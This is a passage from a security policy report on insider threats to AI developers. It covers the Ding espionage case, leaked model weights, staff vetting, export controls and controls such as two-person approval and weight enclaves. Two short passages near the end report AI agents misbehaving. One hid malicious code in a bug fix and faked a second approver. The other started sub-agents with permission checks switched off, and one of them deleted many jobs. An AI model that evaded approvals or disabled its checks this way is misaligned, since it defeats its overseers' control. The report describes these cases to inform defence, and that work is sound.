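Google first had a chance to stop Ding on 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. Google noticed, and an investigator questioned him on 8 December. Ding said he wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He then signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer less than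 two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have made that copy after signing the statement.

On or about 29 December, Google learned that Ding had publicly pitched Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing on 24 November. It cut off his network access, locked his laptop and searched his past activity, where it found the year of uploads. It then discovered the trick with the badge from door camera footage. Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. Google's security staff collected his work devices on 4 January, and the FBI searched his home two days later.

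More than 19 months passed between the first upload and its discovery. For the last three weeks of that time, Google knew that Ding had sent files to one personal account, and he had told the company that he had deleted them. The search that revealed the earlier uploads used records Google already held, so an investigator who had run it on 8 December would probably have found them then. The earlier copying had ended seven months before that, but Google could have locked the account before Ding made another copy.

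### Fourteen convictions, then seven

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft in March 2024. In February 2025 they expanded the case to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each per category of document. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial and three hours of deliberation. The FBI called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

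The judge, Vince Chhabria, then considered whether the evidence could support those verdicts. On 29 June he upheld the theft convictions. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. Each espionage count carried up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to ten, Reuters reported.

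Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. They argued that Google had suffered no actual loss, and pointed to the judge's finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product (MLex, 2026). On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In Taiwan, Chen Li-ming got ten years for photographing TSMC's files.

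The case is not over. Ding was appealing his conviction in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors may also challenge an acquittal that a judge enters after a guilty verdict, though The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that the standard is demanding.

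### Proving benefit to a foreign state

American law treats economic espionage and trade secret theft as separate crimes. To prove trade secret theft, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended someone other than the owner to profit from the secret, and knew or intended that this would harm the owner. To prove economic espionage, they must show that the defendant knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

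Chhabria had read this extra requirement broadly before the trial. Ding argued that he could not be guilty of espionage because no government had sponsored the theft and he had never disclosed the secrets to one. In April 2025 Chhabria ruled that the law requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and that a benefit could be strategic or reputational as well as economic (Courthouse News, *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*, 2025). He found that an internal memo about marketing Zhisuan to public universities and city governments was enough to let the charges go to trial. But he already thought it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than take an opportunity it offered.

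The prosecution had to convince a jury that Ding had the Chinese state in mind when he took the files, and the timing of its evidence made this difficult. It had proved that he stole the documents between May 2022 and April 2023. But its evidence that he wanted to work with the state came from September to December 2023, when he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. In his application he promised to help China match international levels of computing power. Prosecutors also showed that he hoped to help two state-controlled entities build an AI supercomputer and develop chips.

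Prosecutors responded that the jury could infer an earlier plan from Ding's later conduct. Chhabria called that a "real stretch" at a hearing in June, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors also pointed out that Ding had downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023, after his dealings with state bodies had begun. The judge doubted that moving stolen documents from one place to another could count as stealing them again, and added that prosecutors had never told the jury that the December download was a theft.

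In his August ruling, Chhabria also found no trial evidence that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding planned to hand secrets to anyone in it. The judge concluded that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Adams and Brown, in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, observe that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine an economic espionage charge. Someone who is improvising is less likely to have had a foreign government in mind from the start.

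A government that buys a better supercomputer benefits from it whatever the seller's motives, and the broad reading of April 2025 leaves room for such a case. If Ding had written his talent programme application before his first upload, the espionage convictions might well have survived. Under the ruling, an insider who steals for profit and only later thinks of selling to a state may be guilty of theft alone, even if the state ends up with everything stolen. Tallies of espionage convictions will therefore leave out some thefts that help foreign governments.

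Economic espionage convictions are possible when the customer is clearly a state body. In 2014 a California court sentenced Walter Liew to 15 years for selling an American chemical company's manufacturing secrets to Pangang, a state-owned Chinese group. But the case against Pangang itself lasted 15 years, until the Justice Department dropped it in July 2026. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* says a criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result, and suggests civil suits and economic measures as alternatives.

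The US government used one of those measures against Ding's backers. On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four Chinese investment entities (IANS, *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft*, 2026). The law it used covers significant theft of American trade secrets by foreign people and organisations. Beijing strongly objected (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). The sanctions do not establish the state link that the prosecutors failed to prove, because the State Department did not have to persuade a jury.

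### A hidden recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 30 September. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September.

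The complaint says that cameras had recorded the engineer near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. Staff allegedly found a second recorder in an unattended bag on 5 October. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Constantin (2026) reports in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that he had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October.

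These are allegations, and the engineer is presumed innocent. No plea had been reported by 14 October. The charge carries up to five years in prison. The FBI's director and the director of national intelligence presented the arrest as a matter of national security, but the published material contains no allegation of a motive or of direction by a foreign government. It also does not establish what the recorder captured. The contents were encrypted, and prosecutors had not said whether anyone had managed to read them. OpenAI says the engineer took no model weights, source code or customer data.

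If the allegations are true, the engineer wanted to record executives' conversations, which login records and download limits do not protect. A lock that kept out employees who had no reason to enter the room would have made the recorder harder to plant, and regular searches would have limited how long it could run.

### xAI's lawsuit and two leaked models

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. Li had helped to train and develop xAI's Grok model. The complaint accuses him of copying confidential files in July, shortly after he accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI shares. xAI says that it discovered the copying in August, and that Li admitted in a meeting that he had taken files and covered his tracks. In September 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. That order was meant to prevent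 harm while the case went on, and did not decide whether xAI's claims were true.

An engineer who changes jobs is a harder problem than one who secretly runs a company abroad, because most people who leave for a competitor do nothing wrong and legally take a lot of knowledge with them. Li's share sale and new job would have looked innocent on their own. An employer can reasonably check for unusual copying when someone resigns, but Li had allegedly finished copying by then.

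In the two best-known leaks of model weights, the developer had already given outsiders a copy. Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The leak presumably came from someone with approved access, but nobody has publicly established who. Meta's vetting of applicants could do little to protect the files once so many people had copies, and a deterrent such as a hidden mark in each copy would have worked only if recipients knew about it.

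In January 2024, an anonymous user posted an unfamiliar model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Other users noticed that it answered much like Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. Because the leaker worked for a customer, no background check by Mistral would have covered that person.

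Neither leak involved a foreign spy as far as anyone has shown, and a spy would have had no reason to publish the files.

### The cases compared

| Case | Insider's role | Asset | Motive | How it came to light | Delay | Proven link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Engineer on the data centre software platform | Chip and cluster documents | Profit from his own start-up | Google heard about his pitch to investors | 19 months from the first upload | No; acquitted on those counts |
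| OpenAI recorder (alleged) | Engineer | Executives' conversations | None alleged | Staff found the device | About two days from installation | None alleged |
| Li, xAI (alleged) | Engineer on Grok | Confidential files | A job at a rival, according to xAI | xAI discovered the copying | Weeks | None alleged |
| LLaMA | Unknown, presumably an approved user | Weights shared with researchers | Unknown | Public post | About a week from the models' announcement | No |
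| Mistral | Customer's employee | Compressed weights of an older model | Enthusiasm, according to Mistral | Public post | Days from the post to confirmation | No |

No company or government appears to have publicly confirmed that an insider stole the weights of a closed frontier model. The closest case is the leak of LLaMA, whose weights Meta had deliberately sent to outside researchers. The case for protecting frontier weights against insiders therefore rests on the weights' value and on how spies have worked in other industries, rather than on a series of known thefts.

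Three of the five cases came to light through public acts. Ding spoke at a conference, and the people who leaked LLaMA and Mistral's model posted them online. If any of them had quietly passed the files to a single buyer, the victim might never have known. At TSMC, internal monitoring detected unusual access, but only after nearly two years.

This makes the known cases a poor guide to what a capable intelligence service would do. A trained insider would avoid investor conferences and might stop after one successful theft. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years before the bureau caught him, even though catching spies was part of its job. No state-run theft of weights has been proven. Companies may have kept such insiders out, states may have found easier methods such as distillation, or thefts may have gone unnoticed, and there isn't enough public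 evidence to determine which explanation is right.

Victims also decide which cases become public. Google called in the FBI, and xAI sued an engineer who was leaving for a competitor. A company that catches an employee early may prefer to dismiss them quietly, especially if a trial would reveal more of its secrets or worry its investors. The public record probably omits many small cases that ended this way, along with the controls that worked in them.

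In the proven cases, commercial motives are better established than state direction, partly because they leave better evidence, such as a start-up's registration papers and presentations or the contract for a new job. Intelligence handlers try to leave no comparable records, and a government that learns of a handler through its own spies may not want to explain in court how it knows. The clearest evidence of state involvement at technology companies concerns North Korean workers hired under false identities, and much of that scheme is about earning wages.

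None of the five cases took place on the floor of a data centre. Ding worked on data centre technology but copied documents on an ordinary work laptop, and the OpenAI recorder was in an office. The cases therefore don't show how much danger technicians, guards or a chip vendor's engineers pose. Encryption and escorts may have made theft from the machines too difficult, or thieves may have preferred the offices because documents there were easier to reach. Nor do the cases show that an operator could safely cut back on controls at the racks.

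## Vetting staff and contractors

Linwei Ding had worked at Google for three years before he uploaded the first file, so no check at hiring could have found the theft. Vetting has to continue after people are hired, and it should be strictest for the jobs in which someone could do the most harm. According to the *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, a federal guide, US government agencies judge how much damage someone in a position could do and vet more thoroughly as the potential harm rises.

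### Five sensitivity levels

The SL5 Task Force has adapted this approach for AI companies. In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues ask a company to give every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the position's access to the most capable models and to the systems that protect them. They also ask the company to review each position's level once a year and whenever its duties change.

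The draft describes SenL-1 as baseline corporate access and SenL-5 as custody of the weights, and leaves full definitions to a separate document. The jobs in this table therefore illustrate where five people at a data centre might fall.

| Level | Example | Checks | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Payroll clerk in the site office | Disclosure form, repeated screening every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement, acceptance of monitoring |
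| SenL-2 | Subcontractor's cooling engineer, working outside the protected rooms | Disclosure form | None beyond SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Engineer who maintains cluster software but cannot open the weights | Disclosure form | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Administrator of the system that controls logins | Disclosure form, interviews with the applicant and referees | Two-person control, notice of travel |
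| SenL-5 | Technician who works unescorted on machines that hold weights | Disclosure form, interviews, repeated screening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

The technician needs the highest level, SenL-5, even without a login, because only people who hold it may enter the protected rooms unescorted. A company that graded jobs by seniority or computer permissions would probably put the technician near the bottom.

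Everyone fills in what the draft calls a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long questionnaire that the US government gives to people who need a security clearance. The SF-86 covers past homes and jobs, relatives and contacts abroad, debts, arrests and drug use. A company using the private version can check the answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. Lying on the government form is a federal crime, while someone who lies on a company's form mainly risks losing the job.

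Requiring extensive disclosure from a payroll clerk seems hard to justify. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article on vetting and export controls, suggests a lighter system. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on government lists of restricted people. The company would then have more time to vet the few people who could move weights or switch off a model's safeguards, and it would hold fewer sensitive files.

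Vetting includes interviews from SenL-4 upwards. They let the company ask about gaps in the form and compare the applicant's account with what referees remember. A trained agent will have prepared for this, but an interviewer may still learn about a grievance or a debt that isn't in any database.

Rescreening every 13 months instead of every 18 makes little difference. Even at the top level, if a spy recruits an employee at a random moment, the next scheduled check is six and a half months away on average. The draft therefore also requires a new screening when monitoring turns up a warning sign, or when someone moves to a job with a higher level.

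The duties to report contacts and travel may be more useful than the form, because a company can check a travel report against its login and door records. Ding, who hid both his Chinese companies from Google, might well have lied about his travel too, but a false report gives a company a reason to suspend someone's access long before it can prove a theft.

Highly vetted staff are also expensive. Staffing a protected room around the clock under the two-person rule takes two SenL-5 holders for 168 hours a week, or 8.4 full-time jobs at 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Escorting visitors adds to the work. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so. A company that began looking for custodians only then would probably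 miss the target. The draft lets people start work with provisional access while their vetting continues, as long as other controls make up for the missing checks.

### Passing the duties down to a subcontractor

Suppose the cooling engineer in the table works for a small firm that the landlord has hired. The developer can't directly require the engineer to fill in a disclosure form, so it has to put the requirement in its contract with the cloud company. The cloud company must then put it in its contract with the landlord, and the landlord in its contract with the engineer's firm. If any of these contracts leaves it out, the engineer doesn't have to fill in the form.

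Contracts need to cover more than the initial vetting. A maintenance firm usually sends whoever is on shift, so the site needs a list of named people it will admit and a ban on last-minute substitutes. The firm should also have to report promptly when someone on the list leaves, changes jobs or runs into serious trouble. Otherwise a dismissed engineer's badge may keep working for weeks because nobody at the data centre knows about the dismissal.

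The companies involved also have to decide who reads the answers to vetting questions. A small cooling firm has no use for a file on its engineer's debts and foreign relatives, and probably can't store it safely. But if the firm passes on only a yes or no, the developer won't have the information that would make the engineer's strange 3 a.m. visit look serious. One solution is for a single screening company to vet everyone on the site, keep the files, and alert a named security officer when something changes.

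If a pump fails at night inside a protected room, the engineer who repairs it may hold only SenL-2. The SenL-5 holder who escorts the engineer needs enough technical knowledge to follow the repair and, for example, to tell a coolant sensor from a storage device. The site must also log the repair.

Rescreening every 18 months also does little in a trade where people often change employers before then. Almost all the protection against short-term workers comes from the first check and the escort.

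### Applicants with false identities

North Korea has placed many remote computer workers in foreign companies under false identities. *Mitigating insider risk* (2025), by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the scheme based on allegations that the Justice Department published in June 2025. The workers used AI to write false CVs, correspond with employers and pass video interviews, sometimes with deepfakes (synthetic images or voices that imitate a person). Accomplices in the United States helped them. The companies then sent laptops to people they thought were ordinary remote employees. Once hired, according to prosecutors, the workers copied sensitive data and extorted their employers.

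A criminal record check is a poor defence against an applicant who has stolen the identity of a law-abiding American, because the check will come back clean. The employer has to establish that the person in the interview, the person on the documents and the person using the laptop are the same.

The best check is to meet the applicant. Someone from the company can examine original identity documents, compare the applicant's face with recordings of the interviews, and hand over the laptop. If nobody from the company can attend, a trusted local agent could do the same. The employer should also look up referees' telephone numbers itself, because an accomplice may answer any number the applicant supplies.

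Some checks work only after hiring. In several American cases, an accomplice kept company laptops running at home while workers abroad controlled them over the internet. The laptops appeared to be in the right place, but they had remote-control equipment attached or software installed. An employer can look for such tools and can ask new employees to come to an office at short notice, though honest remote workers may find this annoying.

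This kind of fraud is a small risk among guards and hardware technicians, who have to work on site. The risk is greater among remote administrators and support staff, including those at suppliers. Crowell & Moring point out that such workers often have elevated privileges, which makes them especially dangerous. The SL5 design removes much of this risk because every point of access to the protected network is inside a protected room, so nobody can work on the network remotely.

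Identity checks do not help against an agent who applies under their own name, with a real degree and a real employment history.

### What a private employer cannot see

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk from insiders, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch. Much of the evidence against such a person, if any exists, is in government files. An AI company can search court records and call former employers, but it has no right to search intelligence reports or earlier clearance investigations. Even if the FBI knows that an applicant's referee works for a foreign intelligence service, the company may hire the applicant without finding out.

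AI companies have started to hire people who used to do this work for governments. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reported that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Some companies pay former intelligence officers $500,000. These officers know how spies recruit, but they lost access to government files when they left.

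State law also limits what a company can do. Most leading American AI developers are based in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies to employers who buy a background report from an outside investigator. According to Just Security, the employer must tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry covers and get written permission. The applicant can also ask for a copy of the report.

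These rules cause a problem for a company that wants to know whether an applicant has ties to a foreign intelligence service, because a report might reveal to the applicant how the investigator found a connection or which connections the investigator missed. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that ICRAA can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because an employer should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. ICRAA allows the check itself, but the company must either do without a report or accept that a spy may read it.

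Other state laws may interfere with checks after hiring. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether companies can monitor staff in California or Illinois as closely as the draft calls for. Illinois has a strict law on fingerprints and other biometric data.

### Proposals for secret assessments, and the case against them

Just Security proposes that the government do the sensitive part of the vetting, keep the intelligence to itself, and tell the company only whether it recommends giving someone access. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum from June 2026, already lists help with personnel vetting among the forms of support that agencies may offer AI companies. Just Security also proposes that Congress override ICRAA and similar state laws for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs, but only where those laws' procedures impede vetting.

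Thiergart and colleagues also think companies may need government involvement, perhaps through classified contracts, information-sharing agreements, or a new law. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that the federal AI Security Center could give companies usable intelligence about insider threats. It also recommends that companies hire security officers who know how clearance decisions work, and build their own clearance systems.

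The main objection to secret assessments is that some will be wrong. Spies are rare, so most people whom any screening flags will be innocent. Investigators also confuse people who share a name, especially Chinese applicants, because tens of millions of people share each of the most common Chinese surnames. An applicant who sees the report can point out that the arrest or the military employer belongs to another person, but one who hears only that the job has gone to another candidate can't correct the mistake. One such mistake could end an applicant's career if several AI companies relied on the same government recommendation.

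A broad exemption could also leave applicants at private companies with fewer rights than applicants for government clearances. When the US government refuses someone a clearance, it normally gives written reasons, as far as national security permits, and allows an appeal. An AI company that was exempt from ICRAA and had no appeals procedure would offer neither.

Privacy is also a security matter because completed vetting forms are valuable to spies. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records, including many completed SF-86 forms, covering 21.5 million people. A company that asks every employee to fill in its own version of the SF-86 will create a similar but smaller collection, including details of debts and the addresses of relatives abroad.

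These objections are strongest against applying secret assessments to everyone, and weaker for a few dozen custodians of unreleased weights, where a single mistake could do great harm. Even for those custodians, the law could let an employer withhold the source of a finding but require it to disclose the basic facts, and could let an independent reviewer with a clearance hear appeals. Lyons's concern about revealing an investigator's methods does not justify withholding facts that would expose a simple error, such as a misspelt name.

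### Foreign nationals and the deemed-export rule

American export controls treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country of nationality, known as a deemed export. If a company lets a German engineer and a Chinese engineer in San Francisco read the same controlled file, it has legally exported the file to Germany and China. Permanent residents of the United States and people with refugee status do not count as foreign persons under this rule.

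AI makes the rule harder to apply. A chip company can label a controlled design and record who opens it, but an AI model can answer a question with controlled information that was not in any file. Just Security argues that this is most likely with unreleased models, which are usually more capable and less restricted than the public versions. A researcher who tests whether a model can help someone design a weapon is trying to get such answers.

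Companies in other industries manage deemed exports with a technology control plan, a written set of rules on who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training, and self-evaluation.

Suppose an AI company wants to test a new model's knowledge of nerve agents. Under such a plan, it would first decide whether the answers might be export-controlled. It would then list the staff who could take part, check whether any were foreign persons who needed licences, and either get those licences or assign other people. During the test it would record every prompt and answer, because a log of opened files would not include what the model generated. These steps would not apply to staff doing unrelated work, such as improving the model's French grammar.

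Getting a licence is slow. Each application covers one person and includes a CV, which officials examine for signs that the person might pass technology on. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. Exceptions let companies release some technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under separate rules for military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security argues that companies may have to keep such employees out of certain weapons-related tests but can usually give them access to the model itself.

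### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere, access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its less powerful models available.

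The ordinary deemed-export rule depends on whether someone receives controlled technology. The letter restricted access to the models whatever people used them for, so a foreign employee could not even use Fable 5 to proofread a memo. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Egan, a former adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, examined the legal questions in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

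Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns. The restrictions had lasted 18 days. The decision covered only those two models, so the government could send a similar letter about the next one. Just Security also cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

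The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls are fairly simple to apply to employees. A company that knows each employee's immigration status and which models they use could respond to an order restricting access by nationality by cutting off only the people it covers. The company would still lose their work, and if they included the only engineers who understood a security system, the model could become less safe while the order lasted.

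### How many researchers are foreign

Roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology figure for July 2023 cited by Just Security. Just Security also cites MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which covers researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences. The tracker found that 38% of them had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier, and that 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions.

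These figures show that American AI research relies heavily on immigrants, but not how many people a ban would remove. The 70% includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied at foreign universities. It also includes many permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rule does not cover. AI companies don't publish their own figures, and none of these numbers covers the guards, electricians and technicians at data centres.

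The loss could be large even if a ban covered a much smaller share. China's state programmes recruit researchers, including people with no previous connection to the country. If an American company dismissed a Chinese researcher to protect its methods, the researcher might take what they remembered to a Chinese rival.

### Nationality or conduct

The argument for excluding workers by nationality is that a government has more power over its own citizens than over other people. It can threaten their parents, refuse to renew their passports or appeal to their patriotism. An employer may be unable to detect that pressure, and nationality is quicker to check than loyalty. Some known cases fit this argument. Ding is a Chinese national, and a ban on Chinese nationals would have kept him out of Google.

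Such a ban would not have kept out the Saudi engineer whom prosecutors accuse of planting a recorder at OpenAI. It would not have stopped Robert Hanssen either, an American whom the FBI had every opportunity to vet. A state that knew about the ban would look for insiders with other passports, and it could pay people of any nationality to spy. The employer might also watch its remaining staff less closely, believing the ban had solved the problem.

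The alternative is to judge people by their contacts and conduct, and American rules on military exports provide a model. Under these rules, nationality alone does not bar someone from access, and in certain cases a company may screen employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other behaviour that suggests a risk of passing on technology. For the most sensitive jobs, Just Security would also apply the government's security clearance standards, which consider foreign influence and financial vulnerability, among other factors.

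Vetting people on their foreign contacts and travel can easily turn into exclusion by nationality. A Chinese researcher who phones her mother every week and flies home each New Year has continuing contact with Chinese nationals and regularly travels to China. The same is true of most of her Chinese colleagues. A company that treats those facts as disqualifying will reject nearly all of them while claiming to judge each one individually.

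A company can reduce this problem by giving little weight to ordinary family life and much more to undisclosed payments, paid work for a foreign body, or concealed travel. It should ask American citizens in the same jobs the same questions. It also must not punish honest answers. If an engineer loses a project after reporting that a cousin has joined a state-owned company, the rest of the team will learn not to report similar ties.

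The China Initiative shows what can go wrong when investigators start from a connection with one country. President Trump's Justice Department began it in 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage. Investigators also pursued academics for not disclosing work in China. By September 2021 they had arrested at least 16 academic scientists, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021).

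Hu, a Chinese-born nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first of them to go on trial. Prosecutors accused him of hiding his work with a Beijing university while he did research for NASA. The FBI admitted at the trial that it had watched him for two years after he refused its request to spy for the United States. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and the judge then acquitted him, finding no evidence that he had meant to deceive NASA. The judge also said that some of the government's evidence showed Hu had made no effort to conceal his work in China. The university had cut ties with him shortly after he was charged.

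The Justice Department dropped charges in several other cases and ended the programme in February 2022. The department's head of national security said that grouping cases by country had helped create a harmful perception of bias. Some prosecutions succeeded, and one of the best-known convictions was that of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who had lied about his ties to China. A check based on nationality would have passed him, because he was an American born in the United States.

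The China Initiative was a programme of criminal prosecutions, so its failures do not prove that an employer's vetting would fail similarly. An employer can move someone to another project on much weaker evidence than a jury needs to convict. Wrongful reassignments harm each person less than wrongful prosecutions do, but they are more common and harder to discover. Hu's case suggests that a company should tell employees exactly which contacts and jobs they have to report before it treats an omission as a warning sign.

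American employment laws also limit whom a company can exclude. They forbid all but the smallest employers to discriminate by national origin. These employers also generally may not reject permanent residents or refugees for lacking citizenship, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. People on temporary work visas have less protection. A company that bars all Chinese-born staff as a precaution against breaching export rules could break these laws, since many of those people are American citizens.

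An applicant's past conduct is hard to judge when the company can't verify it. An American company may be unable to confirm what an applicant did at a Chinese laboratory, and asking Chinese officials could alert the intelligence service it is worried about. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen people who aren't US citizens, or staff in offices abroad, to an equivalent standard. Until someone does, a company can at first give such an employee the access to models that the job requires, but no ability to copy the weights, and extend that access as it builds its own record of how the person works.

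## Limiting what one insider can take

Vetting sometimes fails, so a company also needs controls that work no matter who the insider is. Most of these controls either prevent an insider from stealing without a second person's help or make the theft too slow to finish.

### Fewer people, and two for each sensitive act

The simplest control is to let fewer people reach the weights. Most researchers need to use a model but not to copy its files. In October 2024 Anthropic published plans to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights. It also planned to replace standing access with temporary permission for people who sometimes need the weights. These measures protect the weights from most employees, including careless ones who might leave a copy on a forgotten server, but they do much less about the few people who can still get permission.

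Two-person control restrains the few employees who can access the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A lone thief would have to convince a colleague with a false reason. But two colluding employees can approve each other's requests, and a busy colleague may approve a request without checking it.

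Two-person control works much better in a small group. Suppose that each person with access has a 1% chance of being a spy, independently of the others. In a group of ten, the chance of at least one spy is about 10%, and the chance of at least two is 0.4%. In a group of 100, those chances rise to 63% and 26%.

One spy can recruit another, so spies are not really independent of one another. Chen Li-ming, for example, got TSMC's files by asking old colleagues. Having the system pick the approver at random helps, because a spy with one accomplice among 99 colleagues would rarely get that person. NIST, the American standards agency whose catalogue of controls underlies the draft SL5 standard, suggests rotating approval duty to reduce collusion.

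The approvals must also come from two people, not just two accounts. The rud.is security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a test by AISI in which an AI agent with internet access tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent hid the code inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change. Physical security keys make this harder, because an agent can't touch one.

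Compartmentalisation limits what an insider can gather. An engineer who keeps the model running for customers does not need the training data, and someone who cleans the data does not need the weights. A spy in either job would get only part of what a rival wants. Compartmentalisation does not stop people from taking what is in their own compartments, and it is weak against executives and senior engineers whose work spans several.

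### Split keys and signed code

A company can divide an encryption key so that nobody holds all of it. In one method, a computer picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at the key's value, and gives each custodian a different point on the line. Any two custodians can combine their points to work out the line and therefore the key, but one custodian alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use numbers that wrap round at a fixed limit, and can require three or more custodians by using a curve instead of a line.

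Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting keys between custodians as one way to enforce two-person control. They also want at least one person from the most closely vetted grade, SenL-5, to take part in every sensitive operation on the weights. A split key prevents a lone custodian from decrypting a drive they have obtained. Two colluding custodians can still rebuild the key if it needs only two parts, and an administrator of a running machine may not need the key to reach the weights.

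Signed code deals with part of that problem. The company tests and digitally signs each program, and its machines refuse to run anything unsigned, so an administrator can't simply run a program that copies the weights. A dishonest engineer can still hide a few harmful lines in a useful program, and if the reviewers miss them, the machines will run it. Anyone who controls the signing key can approve any program, so the company should split that key too.

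These controls also fail if someone leaves a way to bypass them. rud.is describes a case at Anthropic in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made the agent start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs. The company has since added controls that would very probably have prevented the bypass.

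### Inside a weight enclave

The draft SL5 standard puts all these controls together in a weight enclave, an isolated part of a network that contains the weights and only those systems that need direct access to them. Suppose a researcher wants to know how an unreleased model represents chemical formulas, which means reading the numbers inside the model as it runs. Her experiment would go roughly like this:

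1. She enters a protected room, which the draft calls a Red Zone, at her office. The entrance is a mantrap, a small lobby with interlocking doors that admits one person at a time and asks for more than one proof of identity. She leaves her phone outside, because the room allows no wireless devices, cameras or microphones.
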